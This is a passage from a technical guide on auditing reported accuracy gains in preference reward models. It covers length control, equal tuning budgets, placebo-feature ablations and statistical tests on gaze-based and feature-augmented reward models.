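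- The coefficient $b$ measures whether the baseline gives length the right weight. If it is positive, annotators favour longer responses more than the baseline does. If it is negative, the baseline overrates length. Zero doesn't mean that length is irrelevant, since the baseline score may already include it.
- The coefficient $c$ measures what the feature adds among pairs with the same difference in baseline score and length. At $c=0.3$, a response whose feature value is one standard deviation higher wins 57% of the pairs that would otherwise be even. If $c$ is 0.3 without the length term and near zero with it, the feature was standing in for length.

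LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients of 0.238 for answer length and 0.029 for headings from a regression of this kind on human votes. A one-unit increase in the scaled length difference multiplies the odds of winning by 1.27, which raises an even chance of winning to 56%. The same increase for headings raises it to only 50.7%.

For a yes-or-no feature, a suitable summary is instead the average change in the predicted chance of winning when the feature changes from negative to positive. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) computes this from a logistic regression that controls for length, and refits the model on resampled data to measure the uncertainty.

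Length control can fail when the responses with a high feature value are always longer, because there are no pairs of equal length to learn from and the regression has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection to the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares chatbots. Length control can also remove quality that comes with length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that a set of improved answers won 66.7% of comparisons according to people but only 49.4% after length control.

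The correction is still useful on the whole. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one chatbot's win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether they asked it to be concise or verbose. Length control narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and brought the ranking of chatbots closer to the ranking from human votes. It makes sense for an audit to report $c$ with and without the length term.

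A coefficient can be clearly different from zero and still barely improve predictions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings of 29,347 responses by 1,396 people. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length and some other features, but using personal information raised accuracy on held-out choices by at most 0.13 points, while a better model shared by everyone raised it by 1.11 points. An auditor should therefore also compare held-out accuracy with and without $\Delta f$ in the regression.

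None of these coefficients can detect leakage. A critique written with knowledge of the label would get an excellent $c$.

### How well a feature must predict by itself

The same model of preferences shows how strong a feature must be to produce a given gain. Suppose three independent, normally distributed terms add up to decide each preference: the baseline's score difference, the feature's contribution and the annotators' noise. A predictor with accuracy $p$ then has a correlation of $\sin(\pi(p-\tfrac12))$ with that sum. Because the baseline and the feature are independent, their squared correlations add up to the squared correlation of the best combination of the two. To raise accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the feature used alone would therefore need an accuracy of

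$$q=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\!\big(\pi(p_1-\tfrac12)\big)-\sin^2\!\big(\pi(p_0-\tfrac12)\big)}.$$

For the best model in Case A, which starts at 72%, this gives the following requirements.

| Added input | Reported gain (points) | Accuracy it would need alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 58% |
| Length | 3 | 60% |
| Similarity | 5 | 63% |
| Toxicity | 6 | 64% |
| All four | 11 | 70% |

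The four added numbers would have to predict preferences almost as well as the reward model's text score does. But the refusal feature alone would reach at most about 50.5% accuracy, and the other features barely differ on average between chosen and rejected responses.

The formula has exceptions. A feature that predicts nothing alone can still help if it corrects a bias in the baseline, as a length input might for a model that overrates long answers. A feature's effect can also depend on the text, the explanation Oprea and Bâra favour. In the regression, a bias correction would appear as a sizeable $c$ for a feature whose probe is at chance, and adding products of $\Delta f$ and request type would reveal simple interactions. If neither appears, the gain must come from something else in the training or evaluation.

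### A gain that comes from leaning on length

A feature can raise overall accuracy just by strengthening the reward model's preference for longer answers. Suppose longer answers win 56% of the pairs in a test set, and a new feature changes accuracy as follows.

| Pairs | Share of test set | Text only | With the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 56% | 80% | 90% |
| Shorter answer wins | 44% | 45% | 38% |
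| All | 100% | 64.6% | 67.1% |

Suppose also that every changed verdict is a switch to the longer answer. In 1,000 pairs, the model then corrects 56 verdicts and gets 31 wrong that it previously got right, and it picks the longer answer 78% of the time instead of 69%. The paper would report a gain of 2.5 points, although the model has only come to favor longer answers more often.

The auditor needs the individual verdicts to show that length explains the whole gain, because a model that judged content better and also favored longer answers more could produce the same two rows. If many switches went to the shorter answer, or accuracy also rose on length-matched pairs, length wouldn't be the whole explanation. An equal-weight average of the two rows doesn't reveal the problem either, since it rises from 62.5% to 64.0%. A stronger preference for length can raise that average when the switched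 pairs differ greatly in length and the longer answer is the labeled winner in most of them.

A more useful figure is the mix of pairs at which the gain disappears. *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports this break-even point for methods that find errors in the work of AI agents, along with its distance from the mix in the released data. Here the feature adds 10 points of accuracy on pairs where the longer answer wins and loses 7 on the rest, so it breaks even when longer answers win 7/17, or 41%, of pairs. In the padding experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the longer answer only 33.7% of the time. With that mix, and the same accuracy on each kind of pair, the feature would lower overall accuracy from 56.8% to 55.5%.

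## Rebuilding the baseline and substituting placebo features

Every reported gain is a difference in accuracy between two trained models, so a badly trained text-only baseline inflates it. In Case B, a better baseline was the main reason one gain fell from 14.5 to 5.7 points before publication. An auditor should therefore train the best text-only baseline that the same budget allows, then check whether a meaningless feature can produce the remaining gain.

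### Equal tuning budgets

Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. They usually try several combinations and keep the best one, so the model that gets more attempts tends to end up with the better score. Suppose one combination in four brings a reward model to 72% accuracy and the others leave it at 66%. If developers try $n$ combinations at random, the expected accuracy of the best one, in percent, is

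$$72-6\left(\tfrac34\right)^n.$$

One attempt gives 67.5% on average, the best of four gives 70.1%, and the best of sixteen gives 71.9%. A team that trained the text-only baseline once and tried sixteen combinations for the model with the added feature would report a gain of 4.4 points even if the feature were useless.

A bad learning rate can lower accuracy by far more than that. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the model card of a small reward model trained on UltraFeedback, reports 70.3% accuracy on 1,987 test pairs. A training run with a learning rate of 0.00005 collapsed to 51.0%, and the developer discarded it. If that run had been the baseline, the difference would have been 19.3 points, the same as the largest gain in Case B.

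The best learning rate may differ between the two models, so a fair comparison chooses it separately for each, searching the same range with the same number of attempts, rather than giving both the same rate. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues searched four learning rates for both the baseline and GazeConcat, and chose 0.00005 for all experiments. Their appendix also mentions 0.0005, which is outside the range they searched and probably a typing error. Since 0.00005 was the largest value they tried, a larger one might have worked better for the baseline, the gaze model or both. Their published validation curves come only from a gaze model, so readers can't see how the baseline responded. An auditor should widen the range until both models get worse at both ends.

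Trying several versions of a feature is also a form of tuning. For each Llama model, GazeReward compares six gaze variants with one text-only baseline. If all six variants were equally good and their test scores varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the six would look about 1.3 points better than it is. Choosing the variant on validation pairs, before looking at the test set, avoids this.

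The same applies to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in every run, which is a fair rule. Oprea and Bâra describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. They monitored pairwise accuracy during training but don't say on which pairs. If they picked checkpoints by test accuracy, both scores are too high, and the model whose accuracy fluctuates more benefits more. An auditor can set aside some of the training prompts to choose checkpoints and save checkpoints equally often for both models.

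Finally, both models need the same training pairs, number of updates and text. The small DeBERTa model beats OpenAssistant's larger one by 10.2 points on UltraFeedback, but its model card warns against reading this as a sign of a better reward model, because only the small one trained on UltraFeedback. GazeConcat adds roughly one gaze vector per token, so a limit on total input length would leave the gaze model less room for text. The auditor should apply the limit to the text alone.

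### Comparing the baseline with published scores

Published scores for the same checkpoint can reveal a weak baseline before any retraining. The best model in Case A began as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, whose model card gives 69.25% on HH-RLHF. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chatbots, tested what is probably the same checkpoint, and Lambert and colleagues tested it for RewardBench. The last column below weights the two parts of HH-RLHF 73 to 27, roughly their shares of the data.

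| Source | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | | | 69.25% |
| *Llama 2* | 67.7% | 68.4% | 67.9% |
| Lambert and colleagues | 70.9% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Oprea and Bâra, text only, after further training | | | 72% |

The combined scores are close, but the two harmlessness scores differ by 12 points. Some disagreement is normal, since the same two sources differ by 3.5 points on helpfulness and 4.2 on harmlessness for SteamSHP-XL, another public reward model. A 12-point difference suggests a different version of the model or an error. On RewardBench, the DeBERTa checkpoint also got every Python pair right and 99.4% of the C++ pairs wrong. A fault in loading or scoring the model would explain this better than its judgment of code. An auditor should therefore reproduce at least one published score with the unmodified checkpoint before relying on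 any of them.

The text-only accuracy of 72% is 3 to 5 points above the untouched checkpoint, a reasonable improvement after further training. Two larger models in Case A, Starling 7B and OpenAssistant's Pythia 6.9B, improved more. Both have a combined score of about 63% in Lambert and colleagues' tests, and they reached 70% and 69% after Oprea and Bâra trained them on text alone. These baselines don't look badly trained.

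The text-only baselines might still have room to improve. Lambert and colleagues list a 3-billion-parameter model, apparently trained on HH-RLHF, that scores 75.7% on the helpfulness pairs, and a Mistral model that scores 72.3% on the harmlessness pairs. A text-only model that matched both scores would reach 74.8% overall. Better tuning could plausibly remove about 3 points of the 11-point gain, but the other 8 would need another explanation.

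In Case B, the RewardBench baselines of 41.2% to 50.9% are far below published scores, and the small size of the base models can't be the main reason. Lambert and colleagues compare ten models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with overall scores from 66.4 to 89.0. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gets 69.5. The overall scores give some sections extra weight and include older test sets, but when all 2,985 items count equally, the weakest of the ten models still gets about 70%, compared with 60.5% for the best gaze model.

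The comparison with those ten models shows that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' baselines and gaze models are both much weaker than the reward models people actually use. It doesn't prove that they trained their baselines badly, because the ten models learned from other, often much larger datasets. RewardBench accuracy can also vary widely without any added feature. Even excluding the suspect DeBERTa results, text-only models' accuracy on the maths pairs ranges from 8.7% to 98.7%. A change of that size on those 447 pairs would move accuracy on the whole benchmark by 13.5 points.

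Published scores are less useful for OASST1 and HelpSteer2 because researchers differ in how they turn the rankings and ratings into pairs and filter them. For these datasets, the only good comparison is a new text-only run on exactly the same pairs.

### The placebo ladder

Even a well-tuned text-only baseline differs from the model with the added feature in several ways. The feature model may have more weights, longer inputs and information from another network. An auditor can separate the effects of these differences by training a series of models, each closer to the feature model than the last. The accuracies in the table are hypothetical.

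| Model | Input besides the text | What an improvement over the row above would show | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | | 66.0% |
| Extra capacity | The same number of extra weights and tokens, with learned values that are identical for every response | Extra weights or tokens help by themselves | 67.0% |
| Constant feature | A fixed number, sent through the same layers as the real feature | The feature's route into the model makes training easier | 67.2% |
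| Random feature | Random numbers with the real feature's distribution | Noise helps, for example by breaking ties or reducing overfitting | 67.1% |
| Shuffled feature | Real values from a different response | Realistic patterns in the values help, even when they describe another text | 67.3% |
| Hidden states | The internal state of the network that computes the feature | A second trained network supplies useful information about the text | 69.4% |
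| Real feature | The feature itself | This particular quantity, such as reading time, has special value | 69.5% |

In this example, a paper would report a gain of 3.5 points. The placebos account for 1.3 of them and a second language model for another 2.1, which leaves 0.1 for the feature itself.

Hidden states are not a true placebo, since they contain more information than the feature computed from them. Substituting them for the feature tests whether a benefit depends on the feature itself or only on having a second network. For a fair comparison, the auditor should compress them to as many numbers per response or per token as the real feature has.

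A random feature with one value per token still reveals the length of the text. Comparing it with a random feature of fixed size shows how much the length contributes. The auditor should also draw the random values once for each response and keep them throughout training, since the real feature stays fixed too. Drawing new values in every pass would discourage the model from memorising its training data, an effect the real feature doesn't have.

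There are several ways to shuffle, and they remove different information:

- Shuffling across all responses breaks every link between the values and the text.
- Swapping the values of the two responses in a random half of the pairs keeps information about the prompt, such as its topic, but removes the difference between the responses.
- Exchanging values only between responses of equal length keeps the information about length and removes the rest.
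- Shuffling separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones keeps any overall difference between the two groups. In Case A these differences are tiny. If a large gain survived this shuffle, the values would almost certainly be leaking the label, for instance through the column-centring error described earlier.

The shuffle must ignore which response won, except in that last test, which uses the labels deliberately. Replacement values should also come from the same split, so that no test data reach the training set.

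### Why the placebo has to be there during training

A quicker test is to train the model with the real feature and shuffle it only at test time. If accuracy falls, the trained model relies on the feature, but a model trained without it might have done just as well. Suppose a feature duplicates information that the model already extracts from the text, and the model gives half the weight to each copy. It scores 72%, the same as it would with text alone. Shuffling one copy replaces half of the score with noise. If the terms are normally distributed, as in the earlier estimate of how well a feature must predict by itself, accuracy falls to about 65%, so the feature appears to add 7 points even though it adds none.

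*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of training with placebos. It examines models meant to turn EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp, into the sentence a person is reading. The recordings come from ZuCo, a dataset whose eye-tracking data also helped train both gaze networks in Case B. Jo and colleagues trained language models on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each model on both.

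Earlier studies had used teacher forcing during testing, which gives the model the correct previous words at every step instead of its own output. The table shows results with and without teacher forcing for two language models, BART and T5. The scores are BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Model and test | Trained and tested on EEG | Trained on EEG, tested on noise | Trained on noise, tested on EEG | Trained and tested on noise |
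|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, teacher forcing | 39.31 | 39.34 | 39.67 | 39.69 |
| BART, own output | 13.69 | 13.87 | 14.05 | 14.22 |
| T5, teacher forcing | 43.50 | 43.53 | 43.47 | 43.63 |
| T5, own output | 16.64 | 15.42 | 15.95 | 15.54 |

BART does slightly better on noise than on EEG. A score of 39 comes from BART's ability to continue a sentence when it is given the correct words so far (teacher forcing), so it isn't evidence of successful decoding. Without teacher forcing, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person was reading. A reward model's score can be misread in a similar way, because the model scores respectably from the text alone, whatever the added feature contains.

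T5 without teacher forcing is the only case in the table with a hint of a real signal. On another mix of reading tasks, switching T5 from EEG to noise at test time lowered its score by 1.06 points, from 16.76 to 15.70. But the version trained and tested on noise scored 16.26, 0.50 points below the EEG model, so the test-time switch made the benefit of EEG look about twice as large. Jo and colleagues report no repeated runs, so either difference could be chance.

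A placebo can also provide evidence for a signal. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained and tested eight models with noise in place of EEG, and again found no statistical difference on ZuCo. They then collected a new dataset, COFETT, in which participants silently recalled the same sentences either 4 or 16 times. The models predicted a vector representing the sentence's meaning, rather than generating words. The correlation between predicted and true vectors was 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 with noise.

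This looks like good evidence that EEG contains some information about the sentence, but the control has a problem. For all eight models, the noise results on COFETT and ZuCo match to every printed digit. Separate experiments on two datasets would almost never agree so exactly, so Zhang and colleagues may have reused the ZuCo results. A placebo has to be trained and tested on the same data as the real feature. The repeated sentences are also a concern, because a model could do well by recognising sentences it had seen in training, even though the training and test recordings come from different sessions.

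### Placebos for GazeReward

GazeReward's gaze models add at least three things to the text-only baseline: a projector, extra gaze vectors and a second pretrained network. The projector expands the predictions for each token to 128 numbers and then to the size of a token embedding. It has 0.53 million weights, very few compared with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its layers include bias terms, so it produces a learned vector even when every input is zero. Feeding it only zeros is therefore an easy way to test the extra weights and tokens without any gaze information.

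The embedding layer could create a much larger difference in trainable weights. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also trained this layer of the reward model, partly because GazeConcat needs two new marker tokens. In Llama 3 8B it has about 525 million weights, a thousand times as many as the projector. If it stayed frozen in the text-only runs, the baseline was at a serious disadvantage. An auditor should check this in the released code before training anything.

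The larger gaze network introduces another cue because it assigns a word's predicted measures to the word's first token and zeros to the rest. GazeAdd also assigns zeros to the special tokens that separate the turns of a chat. The zeros therefore mark where words and turns begin, regardless of how long anyone would look at them. The auditor can test the effect of this pattern alone by replacing every nonzero value with the same constant and leaving the zeros in place.

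GazeConcat may also help by giving the model a preview of the text. Llama processes text from left to right, so it normally can't use the end of a response while processing the beginning. GazeConcat puts the gaze vectors for the whole text first, so information about the last words is available from the start. Including the text twice in the input would give a text-only model an even better preview.

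The gain could also come from adding a second pretrained network. The larger gaze model is a version of RoBERTa, a language model that learned from a huge amount of ordinary text before it saw any eye-tracking data. Substituting the hidden states of an ordinary RoBERTa, compressed to five numbers per token, would test whether the gaze training matters. Word length and word frequency are an even simpler substitute, because readers spend longer on long and rare words. If these two numbers produce the same gain, predicting gaze is unnecessary.

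Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat and five measures is a good configuration to test, because its gain of 6.0 points is the largest on OASST1. The necessary runs are:

1. Text only, with the embedding layer trained as in the gaze runs.
2. The projector with only zeros as input.
3. A constant in place of every nonzero value.
4. Random values with the same distribution and the same zeros.
5. Real predictions from another text of the same length.
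6. The text twice, without gaze.
7. Compressed hidden states from an ordinary RoBERTa.
8. Word length and frequency.
9. The real predictions.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report training times of 20 to 50 hours on one GPU, so all nine runs would take about 180 to 450 GPU-hours for each random seed. If that is too much compute, runs 1, 3, 5 and 9 are the most useful. A gain of 6 points for run 9 and almost none for runs 3 and 5 would rule out most of the alternative explanations, although a second language model might still be responsible for the gain.

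### What the follow-up's ablation leaves open

Lee and colleagues ran controls on their method, which spreads each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. They used Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat on OASST1 and trained each version with six seeds.

| How reading time spreads | Accuracy (%) | Gain over no spreading (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No spreading | 69.23 ± 4.92 | |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.18 ± 1.15 | 0.95 |
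| Fixed bell curve, four times wider on the right | 71.46 ± 2.28 | 2.23 |
| Learned bell curve, same width on both sides | 74.19 ± 1.86 | 4.96 |
| Learned bell curve, separate widths | 74.81 ± 1.32 | 5.58 |

The symmetric curve does almost as well as the asymmetric one, and Lee and colleagues accept that asymmetry can't explain the whole gain. The average learned widths have a ratio of about 1 to 4, as in the fixed curve, but the learned version scores 3.35 points higher, so proportions that resemble human attention are not enough to produce the gain.

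Tuning may explain some of that difference. Lee and colleagues trained the widths with a learning rate of 0.05, a thousand times the rate for the rest of the model, and chose both rates by experiment. The versions without learned widths had no width learning rate to tune.

All five versions use predicted gaze, so the ablation can't show whether gaze helps, or even rule out that it hurts. Spreading blurs the predictions. With the average learned widths, a token keeps only about 19% of its own reading time and the rest goes to its neighbours. Blurring can't add information, and more smoothing brings the sequence closer to a constant. Lee and colleagues suggest that blurring helps by making the model less sensitive to errors in individual predictions. If so, removing the predictions might help as much.

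Three more runs on the same filtered pairs would show whether gaze produced the gain: one with text only, one with a constant sequence, and one with random reading times and learned widths. If the run with random reading times also reached 74%, the gain would be due to the learned widths rather than gaze.

### Runs for Case A

Case A is cheaper to test, because its best model has only about 435 million parameters and the feature is four numbers per response. The constant placebo is especially informative here. Let $h$ be the text vector, $w$ the weights of the ordinary text score, $\phi$ the four weights on the features themselves, and $\psi_j$ the interaction weights for feature $j$. If every response has the same feature values $c_1,\dots,c_4$, the score becomes

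$$r=\Big(w+\sum_{j=1}^{4}c_j\psi_j\Big)\cdot h+\sum_{j=1}^{4}c_j\phi_j.$$

The last term is the same for both responses and cancels in the comparison. The remaining score is a weighted sum of the text vector, so this model can produce exactly the same set of rankings as the text-only baseline.

A model given constant features can still learn at a different speed from the text-only model. In ordinary gradient descent, the changes to $w$ and all four $\psi_j$ add up, so each step moves the combined weights on the text $1+\sum_j c_j^2$ times as far as in the text-only model. With four constants equal to 1, they move five times as far. If length enters as a raw character count of 956, the average for chosen responses, they move more than 900,000 times as far. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, such as AdamW, would reduce the factor to about 1,000. Oprea and Bâra don't describe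 any scaling, so their features may have changed the effective learning rate as well as the information available. To match this, a text-only baseline needs its own search over learning rates for the scoring weights.

The auditor should rebuild the four features from the final replies, without access to the labels, and train the following models.

| Run | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Untouched checkpoint, no training | About 69%, which would confirm that the data and scoring code match the published evaluation |
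| 2. Text only, with separate learning rates for the scoring weights and the LoRA weights, and an input limit that covers the whole conversation | Well above 72%: the original baseline was weak |
| 3. Constant features | Above run 2: the extra weights change training |
| 4. Random features with the same averages, spreads and correlations | Above run 3: noise helps, perhaps by breaking ties |
| 5. Feature values shuffled across all responses | Above run 4: the random values missed some pattern in the real ones |
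| 6. Feature values shuffled separately among chosen and rejected responses | Well above run 5: the values leak the label |
| 7. Four numbers compressed from the hidden states of the toxicity classifier and the embedding model | Level with run 9: other outputs of these networks help just as much |
| 8. Real features without the interaction term | Level with run 9: interactions with the text don't explain the gain |
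| 9. Real features with the interaction term | Well above all other runs: evidence for Oprea and Bâra's explanation |

Run 6 should also use the original feature values if Oprea and Bâra can supply them, because rebuilding the features might remove the error that the run is meant to find. If run 9 reaches only 73% or 74% with the rebuilt features, the auditor should compare the rebuilt and original values for each response. DeBERTa-v3-base, which had no earlier preference training, is a good second model for the whole series.

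## Working out whether the gain exceeds chance variation

A reported gain has two sources of chance variation, the test set and the training seed. The test set is finite, so it may contain pairs that happen to suit one model. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so training the text-only baseline twice with different seeds would produce slightly different accuracies. Reducing both kinds of variation requires more test pairs and more training runs, because each addresses only one source.

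### Variation from the test set

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from its long-run value. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. With OASST1's 416 test pairs and an accuracy of 66%, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.6 points either way. The standard error is 2.6 points for the HelpSteer2 baselines and 0.9 points for the RewardBench baselines.

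In Case B, GazeConcat with five measures raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on OASST1 from 65.9% to 70.2%. If each model had faced its own 416 pairs, the standard error of the gain would be 3.2 points, and a gain of 4.3 would be unremarkable. But both models faced the same pairs, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. The McNemar test therefore uses only the pairs whose verdict changed. If the feature corrects $b$ pairs and spoils $c$, then

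$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If the feature made no difference, each changed verdict would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and $z$ would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. A gain of 4.3 points is a net gain of 18 correct pairs, but the total number of changed verdicts can't be calculated from the two accuracies. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature made no difference.

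| Verdicts changed | Corrected | Spoiled | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 0 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| 60 | 39 | 21 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 84 | 51 | 33 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 120 | 69 | 51 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| 180 | 99 | 81 | 1.3 | 0.18 |

The last row is roughly what two models with unrelated errors would produce. The same published gain can be strong or negligible evidence of a real improvement, so an auditor needs each model's result on every test pair. If there are several seeds, the auditor should average each pair's result over them before comparing the models.

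When the verdicts aren't available, an auditor can use the standard error of one model's accuracy as a rough estimate of the standard error of the difference between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models question by question and found that the two standard errors were about the same on most benchmarks. The table applies this rule to the largest gain for each base model in Case B.

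| Test set | Base model | Largest gain (points) | Estimated standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 9.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

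The largest RewardBench gains are all more than eight standard errors, so the chance selection of test items can't explain them. The rule may overestimate chance variation for GazeReward, because models that start from the same checkpoint probably agree more than most pairs do, and GazeReward's OASST1 and HelpSteer2 figures average three runs. Wang tested the rule only on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, not on preference labels.

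These calculations rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate on small slices of a test set. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 100 questions and found that 95% intervals based on it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 pairs right, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval, one of the replacements they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. For McNemar's test, an exact binomial calculation replaces the approximation. If a feature corrects 8 errors and introduces 2, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.06 and the exact calculation gives 0.11.

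### Variation from the training seed

The asterisks that mark significant gains in the GazeReward paper appear to depend on variation between seeds. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on OASST1, GazeConcat with reading time has an asterisk for a gain of 3.1 points, where the baseline varied by only 0.5 points and the gaze model by 0.4. The largest gain on that dataset, 6.0 points for Llama 3 8B, has no asterisk, and its baseline varied by 2.1 points. This suggests that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested whether the gain would recur with new seeds on the same 416 pairs, which leaves open whether it would recur on new pairs.

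Three runs are also too few to measure the spread in accuracy across seeds well. If accuracies are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.5 points from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 3.1 points.

The follow-up by Lee and colleagues suggests that the spread may be larger. They trained GazeConcat with reading time six times on each Llama model and found standard deviations of 3.9 points for the Instruct version and 4.9 for Llama 3 8B. The original standard deviations for the same feature were 0.4 and 0.6. If the true spread were the same in both studies, chance would produce a difference this large only 1% to 2% of the time for each model. The data or code may have differed, or a few training runs may have failed. For example, one run at 59% and five at 71% would give the mean and standard deviation that Lee and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B. In that case,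 spreading out the gaze would gain only 3.6 points over a successful run, and the other 2 points of the gain would come from avoiding a failed run.

The larger spreads also weaken some of the original results. An average of three runs would have a standard error of 2.2 points for the Instruct version and 2.8 for the other, not counting variation in the baseline. The original gains for this feature were only 3.1 and 3.8 points.

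To test the follow-up's own gains against seed variation, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of the two methods over $k$ runs each. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{k}}.$$

The intervals below use the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from six runs.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
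|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out against original gaze: OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeConcat | 6.35 | 1.7 | 2.3 to 10.4 |
| Same, Llama 3 8B | 5.58 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 10.7 |
| Spread-out against original gaze: OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeAdd | 1.59 | 0.7 | 0.0 to 3.2 |
| Same, Llama 3 8B | 1.90 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| Spread-out against original gaze: HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 3.16 | 1.6 | −0.7 to 7.0 |
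| Spread-out against original gaze: UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 8.55 | 0.9 | 6.3 to 10.8 |
| Asymmetric against symmetric curve: OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 0.62 | 0.9 | −1.5 to 2.7 |

With GazeConcat, the gains on OASST1 and UltraFeedback exceed seed variation, but the gain on HelpSteer2 may not. The advantage of an asymmetric curve is smaller than its standard error, and Lee and colleagues call it small relative to the variation between seeds. They list the same six seeds, 41 to 46, for all experiments, so comparing the methods seed by seed might reduce the uncertainty in these differences.

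The intervals don't include variation from the test set. If the OASST1 test set is about as large as the original one, this variation adds a standard error of at most about 2.3 points. The combined standard error for the first row is then at most 2.9 points, and the gain is still more than twice that.

Changing the random seed often has a large effect on fine-tuning results. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on standard language-understanding tasks and found standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.3 points on three of them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed in LoRA training and found about twice as much variance from training as from the sampling of test items. The balance between these two sources of variance differs by benchmark. When Wang compared models that differed only in their seed, significant differences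 appeared more often than test-set variation would predict on one benchmark and less often on another.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward model scoring layers on the same data and the same frozen language model. The rewards they gave to the same response had an average variance above 4. This variance doesn't measure how much accuracy varies, because adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves their order unchanged.

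A reward model that writes out its verdict adds another source of variation, because it may answer the same question differently each time. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reports standard deviations of 0.22 to 1.48 points when chatbots repeat the same benchmark. Averaging several answers per question reduces this variation. In a hypothetical example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that using ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

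When an AI judge supplies the labels, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty to the measured gain. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications. Adding more test pairs makes this problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a value that depends on one particular judge.

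### Choosing the best of six variants

Reporting only the best of GazeReward's six gaze variants for each Llama model tends to overstate the gain, because the highest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.

The results for Llama 3 8B on OASST1 are close to this pattern. The six accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so luck alone would put the best about 1.6 points above their average. It is 1.7 points above. The average gain over all six variants avoids this selection effect:

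| Test set | Base model | Gain of the best variant (points) | Average gain of all six (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 9.1 | 6.3 |

The average is too harsh if some variants really are better than others. The Bonferroni correction instead keeps the best variant but multiplies its p-value by six. Under Wang's rule of thumb, the 6.0-point gain has a p-value of about 0.01, which becomes 0.06, and the 9.1-point gain has one of about 0.0005, which becomes 0.003. The correction is stricter than necessary when the variants' scores rise and fall together, as they do if they share a test set.

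All 30 gains on OASST1 and HelpSteer2 are positive, but they come from comparisons with only six baselines on two test sets. A baseline that scores low by chance inflates every gain measured against it. If each baseline were equally likely to score above or below its gaze models, all six would score below once in 64 times. The positive gains are therefore some evidence that the gaze models are better, but far weaker evidence than 30 independent successes would be.

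### Pairs that share a prompt

The standard errors above assume that the pairs are independent. If a dataset forms several pairs from one prompt, a feature that helps with one will often help with the others, so those pairs provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs.

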